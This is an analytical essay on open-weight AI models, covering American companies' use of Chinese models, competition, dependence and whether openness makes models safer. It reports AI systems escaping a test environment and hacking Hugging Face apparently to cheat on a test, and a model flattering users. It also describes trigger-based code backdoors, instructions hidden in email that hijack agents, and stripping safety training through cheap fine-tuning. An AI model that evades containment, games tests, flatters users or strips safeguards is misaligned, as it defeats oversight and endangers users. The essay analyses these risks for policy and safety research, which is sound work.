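Nobody has a reliable count of the American businesses using open-weight models. A company can download one without paying or telling anyone, so sales figures miss much of the use. The available numbers measure different things, and most cover only Chinese models.

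Downloads are the broadest measure. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year, according to the House committees' joint report of 20 November, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This figure covers only open models, so it can't show how they compare with closed ones. It also counts a download for a student's single experiment the same as one used to serve millions of customers.

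Marketplace data reflect actual use more closely. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to more than 400 models, open and closed, and sees which ones they choose. Memorandum reported that Chinese open models handled almost none of OpenRouter's queries in late 2024 but nearly 30% in some weeks of 2026. But OpenRouter's customers chose a service designed for switching between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses. The data also leave out companies that host models themselves or buy directly from a developer.

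Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that an American start-up pitching with open-weight models has about an 80% chance of using Chinese ones. The figure applies only to start-ups using open-weight models, not to all start-ups. It is one investor's impression rather than a survey result, and his firm signed the letter.

The House investigation gives the most detail on individual companies. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for documents and briefings, and reviewed internal evaluation records. The committees describe the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". All three had already acknowledged using Chinese models, so the cases show how companies use these models but not how many do.

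Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on US servers. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

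DoorDash told the committees that its staff had tried models from at least six Chinese companies. It had put 25 model families to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs each. That threshold is low for a large company, since 25 families at the minimum would cost $125,000 in total. Andy Fang, DoorDash's technology chief, said in July that a Moonshot model was "better quality" and cheaper, according to Fortune (2026).

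Anysphere went furthest in building on a Chinese model. It trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code and sold the result as Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding platform. Anysphere advertised performance comparable to the top American models at a fraction of the cost. The committees say the model's origin became public only after an outside developer identified it.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them. This supports the letter's claim about access and explains why spending figures would omit both companies.

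Public attitudes may lead to further undercounting. Capelouto cites a June survey by the research firm Public First in which 9% of Americans trusted Chinese models and 52% trusted American ones. Executives told him that political pressure might discourage companies from disclosing their use of Chinese models, but was not making them stop. Amit Jain, who runs Luma AI, saw "zero evidence of change in posture".

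### Competition among suppliers

The signatories expect open weights to create competition among hosting companies as well as among developers. Closed models leave little room for competition among hosts. ModelIndex.ai's *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same $8 and $40 prices at Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The site's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows hosts charging either OpenAI's own price or 10% more for processing in a particular region.

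Anyone with the hardware can host an open model and try to undercut its developer. Most of the seven companies offering K3 on its first day charged the same price as Moonshot, but one day is too short to judge whether competition will lower prices. K3's licence sets terms for larger hosts that may dampen competition.

Competition among developers is easier to see, though the clearest example involves two closed ones. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's previous flagship at $10 and $50, the same as Anthropic's at the time. Anthropic cut its prices to $8 and $40, and OpenAI matched them within eight days. Cheap open models may have contributed to both decisions, but the timing suggests the two companies were mainly watching each other. Restricting open models would therefore not end price competition, although it would remove the cheapest competitors.

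Some of those competitors may be selling below cost. The House chairmen say leading Chinese developers are running at a heavy loss with help from state funds and subsidised computing power. If so, part of what customers save comes from a subsidy that could end. That would matter less for models that are already public, because an American host's price depends on the cost of its own machines, than for future models, because a developer that cannot recover its training costs may stop publishing weights or charge for using them. The committees also worry about dependence on China because American substitutes are scarce. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

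Closed developers have an obvious reason to dislike this competition. Axios suggested that plentiful open models could turn AI into something like a commodity and squeeze margins at OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Huang's answer, in his post about the letter, was that the world needs both closed and open frontier models. On that view many customers will go on paying for closed services. (Nvidia can sell chips to both sides.)

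The evidence mostly supports him. DoorDash says it uses American frontier models alongside open ones, and Capelouto describes chatbots in which a cheap model sorts the question and a more advanced one answers it. In the routing example with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Sol does a fifth of the tasks but accounts for $0.21 of every $0.24 the company spends. Still, the company used to pay $1.04, all of it to OpenAI. A customer that keeps using a closed service may therefore pay its provider 80% less, unless lower costs lead it to use much more AI. Other customers leave entirely, as the start-up Lindy reportedly did when it dropped Anthropic's models in favour of DeepSeek's.

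### Dependence on one provider

Customers of closed models run the risk the signatories describe. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June to comply with the Commerce Department's order, its customers lost the model for nearly three weeks. A company running its own copy of an open model would have carried on. Developers also retire old models. According to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November 2027, which gives a business one year of certainty.

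Open weights also let customers change a model in ways its developer might not offer. OpenAI does not let customers fine-tune GPT-6.2 Astra, so Anysphere could not have made Composer 2 from it. The work on Kimi gave Anysphere a flagship product of its own, which is the kind of ownership the signatories have in mind. SpaceX bought the company in August at an implied value of $60 billion, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026), though it is unclear how much of that value came from Composer 2.

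However, having a model's weights does not make the model easy to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. The delay presumably comes from the software and tests DoorDash built around the model, and replacing a closed model would take similar work.

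A copy also doesn't guarantee access to the next version. The House chairmen warn that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, within the licence it accepted. But models improve quickly, and after a year its competitors may have something much better. If the company moves to a new model, it will have to repeat its fine-tuning.

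Companies that use Chinese open-weight models also depend on political decisions. Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" these models because of "geopolitical risk", though it had made no decision and set no timetable. A company in its position has to consider that Washington might ban the models, as well as the possibility that Moonshot or Beijing might withhold them.

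Most customers never hold the weights, so their protection is narrower. A business that rents K3 still relies on its host to stay online and handle its data properly. If the host raises its price or shuts down, the business can switch to another host and keep using the same model. A Fable 5.2 customer can also move between cloud providers, but only at Anthropic's price and for as long as Anthropic keeps the model available.

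## The argument from American leadership

Lower costs and more control would help customers in any country. The signatories also argue that American leadership in AI "will be judged not by one frontier AI model" but by whether the country builds an open ecosystem that reaches every sector. Whether open weights serve American leadership depends on what leadership means and who makes the models.

### Three meanings of leadership

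A country can lead by having the most capable model. Open weights contribute little to this kind of lead and may weaken it, because a developer that publishes its best work gives foreign rivals a free starting point. The United States is ahead by this standard. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They also report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10% in China.

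A country can also lead by using AI throughout its economy. Open weights help wherever they make AI cheaper or easier to adapt, and where the model was made hardly matters. Airbnb automates its customer support with a Chinese model about as well as it could with a similar American one. Chinese policymakers seem to favor this kind of leadership. Chan (2026), the Brookings specialist who doubts that a ban could work, told the House China committee in April that they aim to use AI as a powerful tool rather than to reach artificial general intelligence.

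Finally, a country can lead by having the rest of the world build on its technology. Open weights suit this goal well because a developer in Jakarta can adopt a model without a contract or an export licence. But they help the United States lead in this way only if the models are American. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing is pursuing this kind of dominance with cheap, easily exported models. By March, developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a report for a commission that advises Congress on China. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users.

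The signatories base their argument mostly on the use of open models across the economy, such as in factories, hospitals and farms, and draw a conclusion about American leadership in general. This conclusion follows only if the open models are American, and in July 2026 the best ones were not. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, described the letter as a call for American leadership in an area that China "currently dominates".

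### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index above, put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. In points, the gap was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different kind of data and estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla, which signed the letter, used the evaluator METR's measurements of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, where a task's length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. When the best closed model manages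 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about seven hours.

Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection deserves little weight, because longer records show no steady convergence. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day each major open model's weights became public and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score:

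| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | United States | 175 days |

The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December, the leading Chinese open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind, a difference of 84 days. Closed developers may also have stronger models they have not released, in which case the true lag is longer.

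Open models are further behind in some fields. In cybersecurity, the best one trailed by six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

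### American open models in 2025 and 2026

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss in August, and the non-profit Ai2 released Olmo 3, with its training data and code, in November. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted about 20 American labs publishing good models that month, roughly as many as in China. But many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences, so they had much less impact.

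China leads in open models partly because its companies have more reason to publish them. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these companies lack the chips to serve many users while training their next model, and that open release attracts investors and talent. American labs with plenty of chips and paying customers give up more revenue by publishing. China's lead may therefore partly reflect its limited computing power.

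American developers caught up considerably in the autumn of 2026. Reflection AI, a New York start-up, unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October, and Meta soon followed with Muse Spark Open. Without these two, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one, according to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. He thought they had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. Then Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon (2026) published scores for the main American open models alongside their rivals:

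| Model | DeepSWE (software engineering) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | AutomationBench-AA (office work) | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 75.2 | 65.2 | 76.4 | 70.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 35.7 |
| GLM 5.3 (Chinese) | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 | 5.7 |
| Amazon Ergo | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 | 2.9 |
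| Meta Muse Spark Open | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 | 1.0 |
| Reflection Beam | 42.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Amazon ran many of these tests itself, though the office-work scores come from an independent leaderboard. Nemotron's scores are so low that they may partly reflect how the testers set up the model.

K3.1 Pro beats the best closed model on DeepSWE but gets about half that model's score on the science tasks. An average lag of three months therefore understates the gap for a laboratory and overstates it for many software companies. Ergo is clearly the strongest American open model, and the others fall well short on the harder tests. The House committees' ranking, which placed the best American open model tenth, predates Ergo.

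Ergo also beat K3.1 Pro, 65.4 to 58.6, on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses that the company had kept out of training. Amazon considers private tasks the fairest measure because public tests can leak into training data. But the private tasks may resemble the work Amazon designed Ergo to do.

### Dependence, and the comparison with Huawei

In their joint report of 20 November, the House chairmen argue that cheap Chinese models are following the same path as earlier Chinese hardware. They begin with Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment a House committee described as a threat in 2012. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. DJI's drones spread among police departments, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

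The chairmen see China's open releases as a deliberate strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

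The Chinese state seems to have embraced a practice that companies began for their own reasons. Stanford researchers found that DeepSeek apparently made its breakthrough with little direct state support, and that Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a symposium only afterwards, The Decoder reports. Stanford HAI, which published the research, describes a wide range of companies whose ways of making money from open models may not last. This history matters for judging Beijing's intentions, but less for customers, who can become dependent on a supplier whatever its motives.

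The comparison with Huawei is weakest for models that companies have already downloaded. Unlike network equipment, a downloaded model doesn't need spare parts or software updates from its supplier, and Beijing cannot switch it off. Models are also usually easier to replace. DoorDash's worst case was six months for one model, compared with years for the network equipment. However, the chairmen point out that inspectors can find a radio on a tower more easily than a model, which developers can rename and build into products whose users never learn where it came from.

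The comparison works better for future models, because a company that wants to keep up needs someone to publish a successor. Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of the leverage this creates. Suppose Chinese developers had stopped publishing on 3 December. Their users would have kept K3.1 Pro, and if American open models had stayed about 177 days behind the closed frontier, one would have matched it 84 days later, in late February 2027. On this measure, Beijing could have delayed progress for American users of open models by about three months, and by considerably more before the autumn releases.

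A ban on Chinese models would reduce this leverage by ending their use sooner, but it would not persuade a developer in Jakarta to switch to an American model. Restricting all open models would be worse for American leadership, since it would also prevent Meta and Amazon from supplying the alternative. The chairmen do not propose that, and they largely agree with the letter's signatories that the United States needs its own open models. They want an American open-weight initiative, and their committees examined whether companies must now choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), also blamed the United States for not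 competing seriously in low-cost open models.

Huang considers the larger fear misplaced. "There's no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road," he told Axios in July, putting the chance at zero. He also rejected the idea of a race with an endpoint, since both countries will go on using AI. The American advantage in computing power supports his view that the largest companies will survive, though "zero" is too confident. Smaller American developers of open models are more vulnerable, because their most direct competitors give away better products. His answer also barely addresses the chairmen's main worry that American AI companies could prosper while hospitals and utilities came to rely on Chinese models.

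### Backdoors and hidden behaviour

Huang advises running Chinese models in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. This is a good defense against one kind of "backdoor", a hidden channel to Beijing, because a model without a network connection cannot send data to anyone.

It is a weaker answer to the risk of harmful output. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase or date appears, and then insert a flaw into the code it writes. The sandbox would not help once the company ran that code elsewhere. Customising the model might not help either, because a company's own training data would probably not contain the trigger.

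The available evidence mostly concerns weaknesses that may be accidental. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. CNAS cites a US government evaluation from September 2025 in which software agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. Such instructions might be hidden in an email the agent reads, so any criminal could exploit this weakness without help from Beijing. The evaluation's results may not apply to newer models such as K3.1 Pro.

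The risk also depends on the task. Airbnb's summaries of support cases can stay inside a closed system, and an employee can check them. An agent that sends messages, changes files or writes software for a power company needs outside access to be useful, and a strict sandbox would remove that access. Huang's advice therefore works best for tasks that require little outside access.

### Whether Beijing will keep allowing open releases

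The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but he thinks they have not yet decided how to balance openness and control. The day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness", and also called for AI to be secure and controllable.

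Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He finds it more plausible that officials would act if open models threatened Chinese computer systems. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that some policy analysts thought in early July that a change might be imminent.

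By early December, Beijing had not stopped Chinese companies from releasing open models. Zhipu released GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, in August, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November. This is modest evidence that Beijing tolerates more risk than the analysts expected. The companies' own incentives could change before Beijing's policy does, because a developer with enough chips to serve its customers would have less reason to give its best model away.

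A Chinese clampdown would inconvenience American companies for a few months. It would also leave American developers with the best new open models, without Washington having to impose a ban.

### What the signatories want the government to fund

The letter's requests for computing power, shared datasets and evaluations are more directly relevant to American leadership than its warning about restrictions, but the signatories don't say how much these would cost.

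Computing power would cost the most. At $3 an hour each, the round price used above for K3's hardware, 10,000 accelerators would cost about $260 million a year. A federal task force estimated in January 2023 that a shared national resource for AI research would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Money may not be enough, since CNAS says chip production is limiting the AI build-out in 2026. If supply is fixed, a subsidy mostly changes who gets the chips and may raise their price.

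The recent American releases also weaken the case for subsidising commercial developers. Meta and Amazon have their own data centres, and Reflection has compute agreements worth billions of dollars (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Public money would make more difference to universities and to non-profits such as Ai2, which received $152 million from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia in 2025 to build fully open models.

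Shared datasets would fill a gap. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Building a public dataset would require people to collect and clean the material and lawyers to clear the rights. Moonshot could download the dataset too, so it would help research in general more than it would improve the American position relative to China.

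Evaluations would probably be the cheapest request to meet. The Commerce Department already tests Chinese models, but by June it had published only three assessments, all weeks or months late, according to CNAS, which wants each one within 72 hours of a model's release. Meeting that deadline would take permanent staff and reserved computing power. Testers would also have to keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them, which would limit how much of an evaluation the government could share. A House bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

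## The argument that openness makes models safer

Government evaluators need a budget and often a developer's cooperation. Anyone with the right equipment can test an open-weight model without either. The signatories believe that this wider scrutiny makes AI safer, and their argument has five steps:

1. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model more closely than a closed one.
2. They find flaws that the developer missed.
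3. Someone fixes those flaws, and the fixes reach the people using the model.
4. Closed models can fail without outsiders noticing.
5. If society relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

There is good evidence that outsiders find flaws in open models, but getting a fix to everyone who has a copy is much harder.

### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories write that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Transparency helps fairly directly in software, because a programmer can read the source code, find the lines that cause a flaw and propose a correction. The maintainers check the correction and publish a new version, which many computers install automatically.

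Weights are much harder to read. Kimi K3 consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, and nobody can look through them for the ones that make it write insecure code. Researchers have to test the model on many inputs or record its activations, the intermediate values it calculates while producing an answer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued a year before the letter that open models differ from open-source software. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that people can see the code in open source, but "we can't see inside the model". He also doubted that many people's contributions would add up as they do in software.

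Amodei somewhat overstated the problem, since people with a model's weights can still see more than people without them. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes detectors that use the weights to look for poisoning, where someone has deliberately altered the model to misbehave. But these detectors only flag a suspicious model and don't supply a fix equivalent to a corrected line of code.

Developers usually correct a model by training it further. This can change other behaviour too, so they have to repeat their tests. The result is a new set of weights, which does not replace the copies people already have. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, nothing changed for anyone still running K3. People also neglect software updates, but a company that has fine-tuned K3 has more reason to put off switching, because it would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

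### What researchers learned from open weights

Some developers had hoped to safeguard finished models by removing dangerous knowledge through "unlearning", a form of further training. Researchers who could modify the weights found that the knowledge was usually still there. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that even the best methods failed after a very small amount of further training on unrelated material. Someone who could only send the model questions might have concluded that unlearning had worked.

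An audit of AI models for electricity grids shows in more detail what access to weights adds. These models quickly estimate how to operate a grid, replacing slower calculations. Their answer should not change when an engineer describes the same grid in a different but equivalent way, but *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) found that it sometimes did. With the weights of two open releases, the auditors could compare trained and untrained versions, trace failures to particular input features and test a remedy. They also needed the exact data-preparation steps and working code.

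Language models have had similar scrutiny. DeepSeek's release of R1 in 2025 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also needs weights for some of its research on model transparency, as it notes in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

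### What outsiders can learn without the weights

Many flaws are visible from a model's answers alone. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English. Testers could run the same comparison on a closed model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the two agencies ran before K3's weights were public, although the model's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

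Specialists call this black-box access, meaning that the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also includes the weights and activations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations are currently black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a regulator investigating an accident usually starts with black-box access too, and needs the developer's cooperation to learn more.

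Closed developers could give outsiders much more access to their models without publishing anything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Evaluators can study a model's internals through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or they can work on the developer's premises. Both carry some risk that outsiders will reconstruct parts of the model. In his 2025 interview, Amodei said that closed services increasingly let customers fine-tune models, and that Anthropic was exploring ways to let them examine activations.

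Official testers already get a kind of access to closed models that few university researchers could arrange. TechInformed reports that when the two agencies compared K3 with closed American models, they ran the American ones with system-level safeguards switched off.

The main remaining advantage of open weights is that they make researchers independent of the developer. The developer of a closed model decides who gets deeper access and can end it. A researcher with a downloaded copy can publish an embarrassing result without permission, and others can repeat the test on the identical model years later. This is a good reason to want some capable open models, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable ones, because a slightly older model will often have the same kinds of flaws.

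### How closed models fail

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a failure of the kind the signatories warn about. The company had been testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test, Axios reported. OpenAI did not identify the problem for around ten days, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before anyone knew whose models were responsible.

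The incident shows that keeping weights private does not make a model safe, but it is weaker evidence for publishing them. The failure came from how OpenAI ran its test, and a company testing an open model the same way could have had the same accident. Publishing the weights would not have given Hugging Face any warning either.

Closed models' safeguards are also imperfect. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The operator of a closed service can at least look for such attempts and ban the customers who make them.

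Outsiders sometimes catch a closed model's failures without seeing its weights. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have recalled the old one.

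### What a developer gives up on release

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once they are released. According to AISI, the developer permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, decide who has access, and withdraw the model.

Most K3 users rely on hosting companies, which can monitor requests and block abusive customers if they choose to, but nobody can impose these controls on someone who runs a model privately.

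The only safeguards that come with the weights are those built in through training, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an early Meta model, for under $200 in computing costs. K3 is about 40 times larger, so removing its safety training would presumably cost more, but only one person has to do it, because they can then publish the altered copy. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

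*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness. It cites researchers who compromised a closed model's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. On this view, restricting open weights would not solve the underlying problem. The objection is fair where closed developers sell fine-tuning, but they can screen customers' submissions, close accounts or withhold the service, as with GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer of an open model can do none of this.

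### Safeguards meant to survive release

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with several models of 6.9 billion parameters, using relatively harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The stricter of two filters removed every document flagged by a keyword search for the unwanted topics, about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The milder one used a small AI classifier to keep some flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

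The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after their initial training.

Training the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid the added safeguards. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records could therefore weaken some safeguards by accident.

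A tenfold improvement still doesn't make the protection very strong. The longest training attempts took about 17 hours on two accelerators, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person could easily train for longer, but they expect good training data to be harder to obtain. Their stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce. A filtered model can also use information given in a prompt. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the defences they tried withstood a combination of attacks.

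Filtering training data is not suited to every danger. Casper and colleagues find that it works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear whether a developer could remove knowledge useful for hacking without removing knowledge that defenders need.

Filtering also produces only one version of the model, so a company that wants a complete version for trusted customers and a restricted one for the public has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get both from one training run. The method, from the software company AE Studio with Anthropic, is called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

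GRAM gives each sensitive subject its own small, removable module in every layer of the model. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared weights learn only some of the time. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can switch the module on for a vetted laboratory, or delete it before publishing the weights.

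The researchers measure the effect with a "compute ratio". A ratio of 0.6 on virology text means the model predicts such text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The ratio should be close to 1 for knowledge the model is meant to keep and as low as possible for knowledge it is meant to lose.

| Test | GRAM | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
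| Children's stories, one removed topic | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Sensitive subjects removed, with only half the training data labelled | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The sensitive subjects in the last row were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When every document had a label, GRAM did about as well as filtering. Its advantage with incomplete labels matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly. A model can predict much of any text from a general grasp of language, so the ratio can be as high as 0.6 even for deleted knowledge. In tests with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew.

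These results are promising but preliminary. Roland and colleagues tested whether the deleted knowledge would come back by training the models further on about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. K3 has 560 times as many parameters as their largest model. They measured how well the models predicted text rather than what people could do with them, and did not test whether the training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

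GRAM would also save an open-weight developer less than it saved the researchers. They wanted five versions of the model, so using one training run instead of five cut training costs to a fifth. A developer who wants one private and one public version would save half, and a developer who wants only the public version would save nothing, since filtering already needs just one run.

Other methods are at an earlier stage. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) explores moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts in mixture-of-experts models, the design K3 uses. Encryption could in principle stop people from running or changing a model without authorisation, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that nobody has demonstrated this at frontier scale. Encryption would also remove much of the freedom that makes open weights attractive.

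### Single points of failure

Separate copies of an open model protect customers from outages like Anthropic's in June, but not from a flaw in the model itself, because every copy has the same flaw.

Suppose five hospitals each use an AI model, and any given model has a 10% chance of containing a serious undiscovered flaw. If the hospitals use five unrelated models, the chance that all five are affected is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all build on the same open model, the chance is 10%, the same as if they all rented one closed model. The protection comes from using different models, which open weights make easier by giving customers more to choose from. But the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen suggests that many developers start from the same one. Fine-tuning may remove an inherited flaw, but not reliably.

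Real models are also less independent than those in the example. *Can Open Be Too Open?* notes that attacks developed with access to one model's weights sometimes work on other models, even unrelated ones. Publishing a model's weights can therefore expose weaknesses in closed models too, which helps both attackers and the people trying to fix those weaknesses.

Open distribution adds risks of its own. Someone can poison a model and republish it under its original name on a site that looks genuine. Open models also tend to have more contributors than closed ones, and Casper and colleagues warn that this gives any one contributor more opportunity to introduce harmful behaviour.

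A shared flaw is also harder to repair in an open model, because each company has to learn about the flaw and act on it, and some will not know which model their software contains. The signatories are right about outages and dependence on one supplier, but their argument is much weaker for flaws in the models.

### Amodei's reply to the letter

Amodei answered the signatories on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He agreed with much of the letter but not with the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely" and wanted testing before release to settle the question. He was concerned that developers lose control of a model after releasing it.

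"Necessarily" is Amodei's word, whereas the signatories hedged their main claim about safety with "may be", so he was partly rejecting a stronger claim than they had made. But his objection does apply to their unhedged claim that open models allow many teams to discover and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it sells closed models, but AISI, which sells no models, describes the loss of control in much the same way.

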